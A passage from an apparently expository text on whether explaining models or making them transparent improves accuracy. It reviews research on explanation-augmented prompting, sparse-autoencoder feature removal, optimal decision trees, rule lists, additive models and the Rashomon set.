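GPT-3's average rose from 56.8% with answers only to 67.2%. Some of the largest gains are based on very few questions. All Snarks scores are multiples of 1/36, and all scores for judging causes are multiples of 1/38, which suggests test sets of only 36 and 38 questions. If so, AMPLIFY answered 33 Snarks questions correctly, compared with 27 for the plain prompt.

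The attributions also explain less of the gain than the table suggests. When Krishna and colleagues chose the examples at random but kept the sentences about key words, average accuracy was 62.0% for GPT-3.5 and 59.3% for GPT-3, only 1.2 and 2.5 points above the plain prompts. Most of the improvement therefore depended on choosing the right examples. The examples that the proxy misclassified least confidently worked nearly as well as the most confident ones, giving 69.8% for GPT-3.5. Random examples from the same pool of mistakes should have worked about as well, so the random ones probably came from the whole validation set. In that case, the useful step was showing the large model questions like those it had got wrong.

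None of the main comparisons tests the selected examples without key words or with random key words, either of which would show how much the attributions add. Choosing the examples with the most faithful attributions gave GPT-3.5 an accuracy of 69.7%, lower than choosing them by confidence. Four ways of computing gradients gave average accuracies between 68.6% and 72.5%. These results don't suggest that accuracy depended much on the quality of the explanation.

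Part of AMPLIFY's gain may also come from getting the model to reread the question and write down what matters before it answers, which is a short chain of thought. In the prompt, the sentence about key words comes before the label, and GPT-3.5 copied this format by listing clues before its answer. For one question about a short circuit, it wrote that a red wire was never supposed to touch the battery, a fact it had missed with the other prompts.

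### Written reasons on newer models

Later researchers mostly replaced the attributions with written reasons. *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) drops the proxy and has the model explain itself, using key words or step-by-step reasons. It reports gains for models with 7 billion parameters but does not assess the quality of the explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has language models repeatedly make their predictions and explanations more consistent with each other, and claims significant improvements in both. However, an explanation that can change the prediction is part of how the system predicts.

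Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested written reasons more broadly in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, and included a control that AMPLIFY's main comparisons lack. They tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and two versions of Llama. Each prompt contained six examples that the model had originally got wrong, with or without reasons. The reasons came from the model itself, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini or, where available, people. The table gives average accuracy across the four models. Its last column shows their accuracy when they received no examples and had to reason step by step.

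| Task | Examples only | Own reasons | GPT-4o-mini's reasons | o3-mini's reasons | Human reasons | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (ECQA) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 77.3% | 75.6% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% | 72.6% | 59.1% |
| Snarks | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% | – | 75.2% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% | – | 80.6% |
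| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% | – | 64.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | 76.5% | – | 80.9% |

The researchers showed each model the correct answer to a question it had got wrong and had it write a reason for that answer. These reasons lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. They justified the correct answer and did not explain what the model had done. When the researchers instead used the model's explanation of its original, wrong answer, accuracy was lower on average than with reasons for the correct answer.

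Reasons from the other two models helped on exactly the four tasks where step-by-step reasoning without examples also beat plain examples. Much of the gain therefore probably came from reasoning before answering, since the examples gave reasons before answers and the models were also instructed to write explanations.

The swapping test supports this reading. Dhaini and colleagues swapped the reasons within a prompt so that they no longer matched their examples. On Snarks, accuracy with o3-mini's reasons was 81.6% when they matched and about 75.5% when they did not, in a version of the experiment with a different choice of examples. Even mismatched reasons were far better than none, and about as good as step-by-step reasoning alone. The content still mattered, since swapping GPT-4o-mini's reasons lowered accuracy on true-or-false logic by 18 points.

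They also tested whether more faithful explanations are more useful. Using each model's most faithful reasons raised average accuracy by about 1 point over a random choice, under either of two measures of faithfulness. But the two measures gave conflicting results for roughly half of the reasons. Under one measure, the least faithful reasons did terribly on mathematics but raised accuracy on the other five tasks by 2.8 points on average over a random choice. Faithfulness, at least as these measures define it, was therefore a poor guide to which reasons would help. The results may not apply to newer models that already reason at length before they answer.

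The wording of the explanations can matter too. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations in prompts can improve performance, and that hand-tuning them on a small validation set can make the improvement substantial. The tuned explanations also benefit from the extra labelled cases in that set.

Models may sometimes make sense of a correction without a written explanation. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) compared prompts that showed wrong and right answers side by side with prompts that also explained the mistakes. People rated 100 reasons that models wrote after each kind of prompt, without knowing which kind had been used. The average ratings differed by only 0.03, but they measured the quality of the models' reasoning, not the accuracy of their answers.

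### Reasons as training data

Developers can also train a model on reasons. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish three ways to do so. The model can learn to write the reason as well as its answer, receive the reason as an additional input, or learn under a constraint derived from the reason, as with the gradient penalty. They note that earlier work on training models to write reasons had found no improvement in predictions.

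They preferred to use reasons as inputs. But people's reasons often give away the answer, so a model given the reason for the case it is classifying may seem more accurate than it is. Their method therefore retrieves reasons that people gave for other, similar cases.

To find out when this can work, they invented a task. Each case is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on which of two particular integers appears more often. The first integer in the list is an index, and the second is 1 or 2. In one example, the list begins 962, 1, and the explanation is

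(962, 80, 40, 17, 27)

Index 962 goes with the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27), and the 1 selects the first pair. The label is 1 because the list contains more 80s than 40s. With 500 different indices and 5,000 training cases, a model without explanations was right about 62% of the time, while one that retrieved explanations was right more than 98% of the time. With ten times as many training cases, the model without explanations was still right only 87% of the time.

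In this task, the explanation tells the model which numbers to count, which it would otherwise have to infer from a few cases. The model must also find the right explanation. When the researchers removed the index from the lists, accuracy with retrieval fell to 54.7%, close to chance.

The model did not always use an explanation as a person would. When Hase and Bansal gave it only the two integers that determined the label, seemingly the most helpful explanation possible, accuracy was only about 75%. Fuller explanations that also included the irrelevant pair had given more than 99% under the same conditions. The model apparently treated the two integers as more items in the list and did not learn that they were the ones to count.

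Retrieving explanations did not improve accuracy on three real datasets, including e-SNLI. The researchers suggest that at least one condition for success was missing. For instance, the explanations may repeat information the model learned in pre-training, or the explanation for one example may not be relevant to another.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) had more success with reasons written by a large language model. Small T5 models trained with these reasons and only part of the available training data outperformed PaLM, a much larger model prompted with chain of thought. On ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, a T5 model 45 times smaller than PaLM outperformed it using half of the unlabelled examples. Reasons from a different model with 20 billion parameters also improved a T5 model with 220 million.

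This is good evidence that written reasons can be useful training data. But the method is a form of distillation, so the result doesn't show that explaining a model's own predictions makes that model more accurate.

### Removing irrelevant features

Like the heatmaps of coloured digits, attributions to words don't show what information a model took from the parts of the input it used. In a biography, the word "she" might matter as a sign of the subject's gender or just as part of the grammar. Researchers can look for this information in the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text, but individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things.

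A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of features that may be easier to read. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, express the idea as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, each v is the direction that represents one feature, and each f is that feature's strength. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to capture, which was 1–15% of the variation in the models studied. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises large strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Crowd workers found these features significantly easier to interpret than individual neurons.

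Marks and colleagues used the features to repair a classifier with a method called SHIFT. They had trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. Gender and profession therefore predicted the label equally well, so the intended one could not be determined from the labels.

To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how the classifier's error would change if each feature's strength were zero. For a feature of strength f and an error m, the simplest estimate is

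change in m ≈ −f · ∂m/∂f

The researchers used a more accurate version that takes the gradient at several points between f and zero. This left 67 features. They looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero and, in one version, trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

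The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% means it was not using gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
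| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is strong evidence that reading a model's features can lead to better predictions on shifted data. The repair needed no new labels, and with further training the repaired classifier did as well overall as one trained on balanced data. People supplied the missing information that gender should not decide the answer. Anders and colleagues needed labelled pictures of an artifact to find its direction inside an image network, whereas SHIFT only needs someone to recognise the feature.

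The experiment does not show whether people would recognise an unexpected shortcut, because the researchers had built the gender bias into the data and judged the features themselves. They also did not compare SHIFT with simply deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies. They built the classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a larger model may have far more features to inspect.

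In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which suppresses unwanted concepts inside a model while developers train it further. SHIFT instead removes features from an already trained classifier, with retraining as an optional last step.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary classifiers

SHIFT's success does not mean that sparse autoencoders generally make classifiers more accurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict something about a text from a language model's activations. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Most of their results come from Gemma-2-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters.

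To build a sparse-autoencoder probe, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods trained directly on the activations. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. They did this with and without the sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates, as a developer would when deciding whether to add another tool.

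With plenty of balanced data, a sparse-autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average test result. They did not meaningfully improve results when training data were scarce or one class was rare. They did worse than logistic regression on the activations when some labels were wrong, and often generalised worse to texts that differed from the training data.

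A weak comparison could have made sparse-autoencoder probes look better. On 60 datasets, the researchers combined each feature's values across the whole text instead of using only the last token. The share of datasets on which sparse-autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

The features did help the researchers notice faults in the data. From one feature, they learned that many sentences labelled as grammatical were not. From another, they learned that a classifier could often identify ChatGPT's texts in a detection dataset by the last character, because those texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But the researchers made the same discoveries by examining the texts that ordinary logistic regression scored highly.

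The results probably differ from SHIFT's because people judged which features were relevant in SHIFT. In the main probe experiments, software chose the features using the same labels that the ordinary methods had.

Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a small experiment closer to SHIFT, in which a language model, OpenAI's o1, read descriptions of eight features and ranked them by relevance to the task. On two tasks with shifted texts, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

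One of the two tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. A judge would rightly keep this feature because it was relevant to the task, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and removing the other features could not change that.

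## How can a transparent model be made more accurate?

Murdoch and colleagues also proposed starting from a transparent model and making it accurate enough to use. Developers can search harder for the best model of a given form, allow a richer form, or supply better features. Each method has raised accuracy, but some of the improved models are much harder to read than the originals.

### What a restriction costs and what it saves

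A transparent model has a restricted form, such as a tree with at most eight leaves. Let R be a model's average error on new cases. The gap between the model that developers end up with and the best possible predictor then has two parts:

R(fitted) − R(best possible) = [R(best of this form) − R(best possible)] + [R(fitted) − R(best of this form)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the accuracy lost because the form cannot express the true pattern. The second is the estimation error, which arises because developers have to choose a model using limited data. It also grows if their software fails to find the best model. Tightening the form never lowers the approximation error and may raise it, but it usually lowers the estimation error because fewer models are available to fit chance patterns.

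A small regression shows both effects. Suppose developers have 20 measurements of each case, but only two of them matter:

y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise

The measurements are independent, and they and the noise all follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If developers estimate p weights from n cases by least squares, and both relevant measurements are among the p, their average squared error on new cases exceeds the noise by

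p / (n − p − 1)

A model that leaves out x₂ has a further error of 0.5² = 0.25, however much data it has.

| Measurements in the model | Excess error, 30 cases | Excess error, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 2.22 | 0.020 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| x₁ only | 0.29 | 0.251 |

With 30 cases, even the model that wrongly omits x₂ is far more accurate than the full model. With 1,000 cases, the full model is nearly as accurate as the correctly restricted one, and the model that omits x₂ is clearly the least accurate.

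The example assumes that developers know which two measurements matter. If they don't, they have to use the data to choose among 190 possible pairs, and with only 30 cases a wrong pair may look best by chance. Murdoch and colleagues warn that sparsity is often difficult to build into a model correctly, because practitioners need to understand how the signals in their data are distributed.

### Finding a better tree of the same size

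A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. Traditional methods such as CART (1984) build the tree greedily. They try every first question, keep the one that best separates the labels, and repeat this on each branch without reconsidering earlier choices.

A greedy method can choose badly. Suppose a machine fails when exactly one of its two valves is open, and each valve is open half of the time, independently of the other. Knowing the state of only one valve doesn't help predict failure, so a greedy method may start with something irrelevant. A tree that tests both valves needs only four leaves and is always right. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some data, a greedy tree does barely better than guessing while the paper's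 own method makes almost no mistakes.

Optimal methods search for the tree that minimises

(share of training cases the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves)

Here λ is the penalty for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it fixes errors on more than 1% of the training cases. The software skips building all trees that start with a certain question if it can prove that none of them will beat one it has already found.

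Optimal methods can also optimize accuracy directly. Suppose a branch contains 80 healthy and 20 sick patients, and a question separates 50 of the healthy ones from everyone else. The other group still has 30 healthy and 20 sick patients, so the tree predicts "healthy" for both groups and accuracy stays at 80%. A greedy method that chose questions by accuracy would reject this useful question. Greedy methods therefore use a substitute such as Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the groups are and falls here from 32 to 24. An optimal method can use accuracy itself because it evaluates the finished tree.

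*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison so far, tested optimal and greedy decision trees on 109 datasets. With the same limit on depth (the number of questions on the longest path), optimal trees were more accurate on test data by an average of 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Greedy trees with no depth limit were slightly more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but they were five times as large. On an electricity dataset, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a greedy tree with more than a hundred, both trained on 10,000 cases.

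The main benefit is therefore a smaller tree for the same accuracy. Babbar and colleagues cite user studies in which people found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand. In one of those studies, people also preferred deeper trees when the number of leaves was the same, so limiting depth is a poor way to keep a tree readable.

Van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees were consistently more accurate than greedy trees of the same depth when they chose the tree size by testing on held-out parts of the training set. When they left the size untuned and had little data, the optimal trees fit chance patterns in the training data, as critics had worried a thorough search would do.

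A better search can't reduce the approximation error, though. In artificial data where a straight line separated the two classes, greedy trees of unlimited size were more accurate than the small optimal ones. Each question in these trees uses only one feature, so a tree can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase, and a close approximation needs many leaves.

Optimal search also becomes very slow as the number of features and the depth of the tree increase. Babbar and colleagues found that greedy choices reduce accuracy most near the top of the tree. In their main experiments, their software tries every combination of questions for the first two levels of a five-level tree, assuming greedy choices below. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, this took about 10 seconds and lost almost no accuracy compared with a fully optimal method, which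 took about 1,000 seconds.

Better search can produce very short models for predicting whether defendants will be arrested again. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a list of three rules found by an optimal search. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check these rules without help, and according to Rudin they are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that requires more than 130 factors.

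### A rule list for stroke

The stroke model by Letham and colleagues shows how a better search can improve a rule list. Doctors already used a simple score called CHADS₂ for patients with atrial fibrillation. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. Letham and colleagues wanted a model that was equally simple but more accurate, and could choose from 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and sex.

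Their software first collects every condition, or pair of conditions, that applies to at least 10% of patients. This leaves about 2,200 possible "if" parts. It then searches for good lists by repeatedly moving, adding or removing a rule at random, and it favours lists with a high value of

p(list | data) ∝ p(labels | list) × p(list)

The first factor on the right is high when the rules separate patients who had a stroke from those who didn't. The second is a prior that favours short lists with simple rules. The risk attached to each rule is close to the share of patients reaching it who had a stroke. One version of the resulting list reads:

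- If the patient is paralysed on one side and over 60, the risk of a stroke within a year is 58.9%.
- Failing that, with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, it is 47.8%.
- Failing that, with an earlier "mini-stroke", it is 23.8%.
- Failing that, with a blocked or narrowed carotid artery but no infarction, it is 15.8%.
- Failing that, with an altered state of consciousness and an age over 60, it is 16.0%.
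- Failing that, at age 70 or below, it is 4.6%.
- For everybody else it is 8.7%.

Lists like this had an average AUC of 0.756 on patients held out from training, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂ and 0.704 for a greedy tree. The lists had an advantage over CHADS₂ because their training patients came from the same insurance database as the test patients. But the greedy tree had the same advantage and still did worse than CHADS₂, so the way developers search for the rules seems to matter.

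Letham and colleagues trained models on an artificial task, recognising finished games of tic-tac-toe that player X had won. Their rule list included all eight ways to get three in a row and made no mistakes on test data. Two greedy decision-tree methods reached only 90% and 94% accuracy. A decision tree can express the same rule, so the gap comes from how the methods search for a model.

The gain in stroke prediction makes the list a candidate for bedside use, where doctors already calculate CHADS₂ by hand. The list is short enough to use the same way, but it is easy to misread. The 15.8% risk for a narrowed artery applies only to patients who match none of the three lines above it. A patient who has also had a mini-stroke gets 23.8%, and the list does not show how much the narrowed artery contributes to that patient's risk.

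Such lists can also change when developers retrain them. One reason may be that many different models fit almost equally well. On a set of home-equity loans, Babbar and colleagues' software found 528 trees whose scores, including the penalty for leaves, were within 0.01 of the best possible. A small change in the data could easily give another of these trees the best score. Murdoch and colleagues think these changes matter less to someone who only wants to understand how a model makes its predictions than to someone who wants to learn about strokes from the rules.

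Averaging the predictions of many lists takes advantage of these near-ties. It raised the AUC for predicting stroke from 0.756 to 0.775, which matched the best black-box model tested. However, Letham and colleagues acknowledge that the averaged model is no longer interpretable.

### Adding curves and pairs

A generalised additive model can represent more complex patterns than a short list because it uses curves for single features and maps for pairs. Curves help when a feature's effect doesn't follow a straight line. For example, the risk of death may rise when a patient's white blood cell count is either very low or very high, which no single weight can express.

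An explainable boosting machine is a model of this kind that developers fit by boosting, which means building up a model from many small corrections:

1. The software starts by giving every patient the same prediction.
2. It calculates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual outcomes and the current predictions.
3. It fits a very small decision tree to the residuals using only one feature, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve for age.
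4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same for the next feature, then goes through all the features again, often thousands of times.
5. It then keeps the curves fixed, ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they could remove, and fits maps for the best pairs in the same way.

Every tree in the age curve uses only age, so developers can add the trees up and plot the sum as one curve. Ordinary boosting also adds up thousands of trees, but each tree can mix several features, so nobody can read the result.

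A map can make a model more accurate when the effect of two drugs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the correct risk score is 0 for patients who take neither drug, 2 for those who take one, and 10 for those who take both, with equal numbers of patients in all four groups. The best model without a map gives −1.5, 3.5 and 8.5, so it is wrong by 1.5 for everyone. A map for the pair removes this error. If the correct score with both drugs were 4, the effects would add up and a map would gain nothing. It could make predictions worse, because the software would have to estimate its values from limited data. Developers should therefore test on validation data whether a map improves accuracy enough to keep.

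Each map also makes the model harder to read. In the example, the first drug adds 2 points for patients who don't take the second and 8 for those who do. A doctor who looked only at the curve for the first drug would miss this. The same model can also have different curves and maps, because adding something to a curve and subtracting it from a map leaves every prediction unchanged. The software needs a convention for dividing the effect between them, and readers need to know that convention.

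The number of possible maps grows quickly with the number of features. The pneumonia data described earlier had 46 features, which means 46 curves and 1,035 possible maps, one for each pair of features. A doctor could look through all the curves in an afternoon, but not all the maps, so a readable model can include only a few of them.

Hospitals could use the pneumonia model to decide which patients to admit, once the researchers had corrected its asthma term. A list of seven rules would be easier to read but would have to leave out most of the 46 features.

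Language models may help people review a large number of curves. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe, interpret and debug generalised additive models. These descriptions can be wrong, but anyone can check them against the curves, which they can't do with an explanation of a black box.

### Better features

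A well-chosen feature can make a complicated pattern simple enough for a small model. Body mass index, for example, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. If a disease becomes more common above an index of 30, a decision tree that includes the index can separate the two groups with one split. With only weight and height, the tree needs many splits to approximate that threshold and still puts some people in the wrong group.

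The model of Arctic clouds applies this idea to satellite images, in which clouds and ice look similar. The satellite photographs each place from several angles. One feature measures how well these views match, since a high cloud appears to shift against the ground from one view to the next. Another measures how much the brightness varies within a small patch, and a third measures how much it changes with the viewing angle. According to Murdoch and colleagues, the researchers developed these features by exploring the data and talking to climate scientists.

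Quadratic discriminant analysis, a standard method, then describes the typical values of the three features, and how they vary together, for cloudy and for clear pixels. It assigns each new pixel to the class that fits it better. The predictions agreed closely with experts' labels, which the researchers had not used to develop the model. Climate scientists could therefore use the cloud maps in their own models and audit the method that produced them. The final model remains readable because it has only three inputs, each with a physical meaning, and most of the difficult work went into finding them.

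People can also find better features by interpreting a model and revising its inputs. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy data that included repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements, partly because the team discovered errors and false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used features developed through this process. This is one researcher's account, not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that developers who compare models on a fixed dataset may overlook the largest gains.

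### Using a language model only during training

Text is difficult for transparent models because it has so many features. A simple model may give each word a weight, but it can't capture how "not" changes the meaning of "good" in "not good". Developers can add weights for phrases, but one collection of 2,313 sentences from financial news contains 39,597 different three-word phrases, and 91% of them occur only once. A model with a separate weight for each phrase would have a very large estimation error.

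Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, get around this with a language model that they need only while fitting the transparent one. Their first method, Aug-GAM, gives each phrase to the language model separately and receives an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the phrase. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The model is

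g(E[y]) = β + wᵀ Σ φ(xᵢ)

where the left side is the rescaled expected outcome, as in any generalised additive model, φ(xᵢ) is the embedding of phrase i, and w is a single list of weights that all phrases share. The coefficient of a phrase is wᵀφ(xᵢ). Suppose w is (2, −1), "good" has the embedding (1, 0), and "superb" has (0.9, 0.2). The coefficients are then 2 and 1.6. What the model learns from sentences with "good" also affects its coefficient for "superb", even if that word is rare in the training data.

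After training, developers calculate each phrase's coefficient once and store it in a dictionary. To classify a new sentence, the software looks up its phrases and adds their coefficients. It doesn't need the language model unless developers want coefficients for phrases that are not in the dictionary.

The table shows accuracy on test data. The language model was BERT, which is now very old.

| Texts | Best transparent model without BERT | BERT embeddings of single words | Aug-GAM |
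|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 85.0% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Film reviews (SST2) | 83.4% | 81.7% | 86.9% |
| Emotions in tweets | 89.2% | 87.2% | 89.5% |

Single-word embeddings helped on only one of the four datasets, so most of the gain came from using longer phrases without overfitting. Aug-GAM became more accurate as Singh and colleagues allowed longer phrases, while the ordinary models levelled off or became less accurate. Aug-GAM was still 4 to 6 points less accurate than BERT itself.

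Singh and colleagues had first trained BERT on each dataset's labels, and embeddings from a BERT without this training gave considerably worse results. Some of what Aug-GAM learns therefore comes from a black box already trained on the same task.

People can check every number behind Aug-GAM's classification of a short sentence. A ten-word sentence, for example, contains at most 27 phrases of up to three words. On one set of film reviews, the rank correlation between Aug-GAM's coefficients and people's ratings of the same phrases was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary phrase-counting model. But nobody can read the whole dictionary, which may have tens of thousands of entries. The dictionary also doesn't show why a phrase has a particular coefficient, because the coefficients come from BERT. Developers can shorten the dictionary by dropping phrases that occur only once, which often removes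 about nine tenths of the three-word phrases.

The second method, Aug-Tree, improves the questions in a decision tree. If a question would normally be whether a review contains "dull", the software prompts GPT-3, another older language model, for 100 similar phrases and keeps the ones that don't make the groups more mixed. The new question might be whether the review contains "dull", "dreary", "lackluster" or one of several other words. The tree keeps its shape, but each question becomes longer. Three doctoral students rated how well the added phrases matched the original, with average scores between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random matches. Single trees improved a lot on some datasets and very little on others, and they were less accurate than the additive models.

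Singh and colleagues used both methods to study how the brain responds to language. Using brain scans of one person listening to stories, they predicted the activity of 95,556 small regions from the words the person had recently heard. On test data, Aug-GAM predicted this activity better than BERT on average, so they could look for patterns in its coefficients without using a less accurate model. In the region it predicted best, phrases such as "are you sure" and "wow I never" had some of the largest coefficients, which suggests that the region responds to questioning or disbelief. Aug-Tree did better in two other regions, which seemed to respond when "says" occurred along with "me" or "you", even if the words were far apart. These are hypotheses from a single listener, and they propose testing them by playing people new texts in the scanner.

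## How much accuracy do transparent models still give up?

On tabular data, a good transparent model is often only slightly less accurate than an opaque one at yes-or-no predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will default. The gap is larger for some predictions of physical quantities. Plain linear models usually lose more accuracy than additive models that fit curves. With images and text, the loss of accuracy depends on how much of the model people need to be able to read, and language models still lose capability when researchers make them more readable.

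### Why a cost seems unavoidable

Let A be all the models developers could train and T the transparent ones among them. If R is a model's average error on new cases, then

lowest R in A ≤ lowest R in T

because every model in T is also in A. This is the approximation error from the previous section, stated as a rule.

With limited data, developers may not find the best model in either set. But developers who are free to use any model can still train both transparent and black-box models, compare them on held-out data and keep a black box only if it is more accurate. If they have enough held-out data, their choice should be about as accurate as that of developers who restrict themselves to transparent models, or more so.

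The rule also means that a transparent model may lose no accuracy. If the risk of arrest depended on age and past offences through a few thresholds, a black box could be no more accurate than a rule list. The argument shows the possible direction of a gap in accuracy, but its size has to be measured.

*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) describes the belief in a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and transparency as widespread. Rudin thinks the evidence for it is poor. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data. She also objects to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 and then blaming transparency for the difference.

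Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference between complex classifiers and much simpler ones once the data have been prepared. She had worked on many high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not come across one that needed a complete black box. This experience is relevant, but it comes from projects where someone was trying hard to build a transparent model.

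Rudin also argues that interpreting results and improving the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm, as they did in her work on New York's electrical grid. But developers could use a transparent model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result. Rudin herself accepts using black boxes to find out how much accuracy is possible. Transparency can therefore raise accuracy during a project, but the most accurate final model could still be either transparent or a black box.

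### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect accurate transparent models. The Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. If L is a model's error and f* is the best model, the set is

{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

where ε is the extra error developers are willing to tolerate. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read.

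A small example shows why. Suppose a score adds up two independent measurements, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best weights are 2.4 and 0.7. With weights w₁ and w₂ instead, the average squared error rises by

(w₁ − 2.4)² + (w₂ − 0.7)²

On a plot of the two weights, the Rashomon set is therefore a disc with radius √ε. Doctors prefer whole-number weights because they make it easy to add up a score by hand. The nearest ones are 2 and 1, which raise the error by 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25.

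The disc contains no model with whole-number weights at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.5 it must contain one wherever the best weights lie, because every weight is within 0.5 of a whole number. Developers would then know that a simple model existed before looking for it.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed this kind of argument in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). They proposed the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models of a given type that fall in the Rashomon set, as a sign of whether a simpler model is worth searching for.

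A large set of models doesn't necessarily include a simple one, though. For example, a set containing every pair of weights with w₁ between 0.1 and 0.9 has no limit on w₂, but it contains no whole-number model. Rudin therefore requires the set to be large and its models to make diverse predictions. She suspects that such sets are common, since very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data. That is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

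The argument also doesn't show that developers can find the simple model, because the search can be very slow. A simple, accurate model may still rely on a shortcut, or it may be wrong about different people than the black box it replaces.

### Why noisy outcomes help simple models

Many outcomes that people want to predict depend partly on chance or on unrecorded facts. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently because one of them loses a job. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues argued that such noise leads to larger Rashomon ratios, where the ratio is the share of models of a given type that perform close to the best. Complex models fit the noise and do badly on held-out data, so developers who test on held-out data choose simpler types of model, which have larger ratios.

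Noise also narrows the gaps between models in a more direct way. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of cases, and chance then flips a share ρ of the outcomes, regardless of the features. Its measured error becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e

Suppose a black box is right 95% of the time and a rule list is right 90% of the time. If 30% of outcomes flip, their measured accuracies fall to 68% and 66%, and the gap between them shrinks from 50 errors per thousand cases to 20. With only 1,000 test cases, the margin of error on each figure is about 3 points, so the two models could easily appear equal.

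The real accuracy gap depends on where the noise comes from. If a borrower's future is unpredictable, the rule list makes only 20 more errors per thousand. If clerks recorded the wrong outcomes, the rule list still gets the true outcome wrong for 50 more borrowers per thousand, and the recording errors mask most of that difference.

If this reasoning is right, transparent models should give up little accuracy when predicting outcomes such as arrests and loan defaults, and more when the features almost determine the answer, as in many physical measurements.

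### Early evidence from courts, lending and medicine

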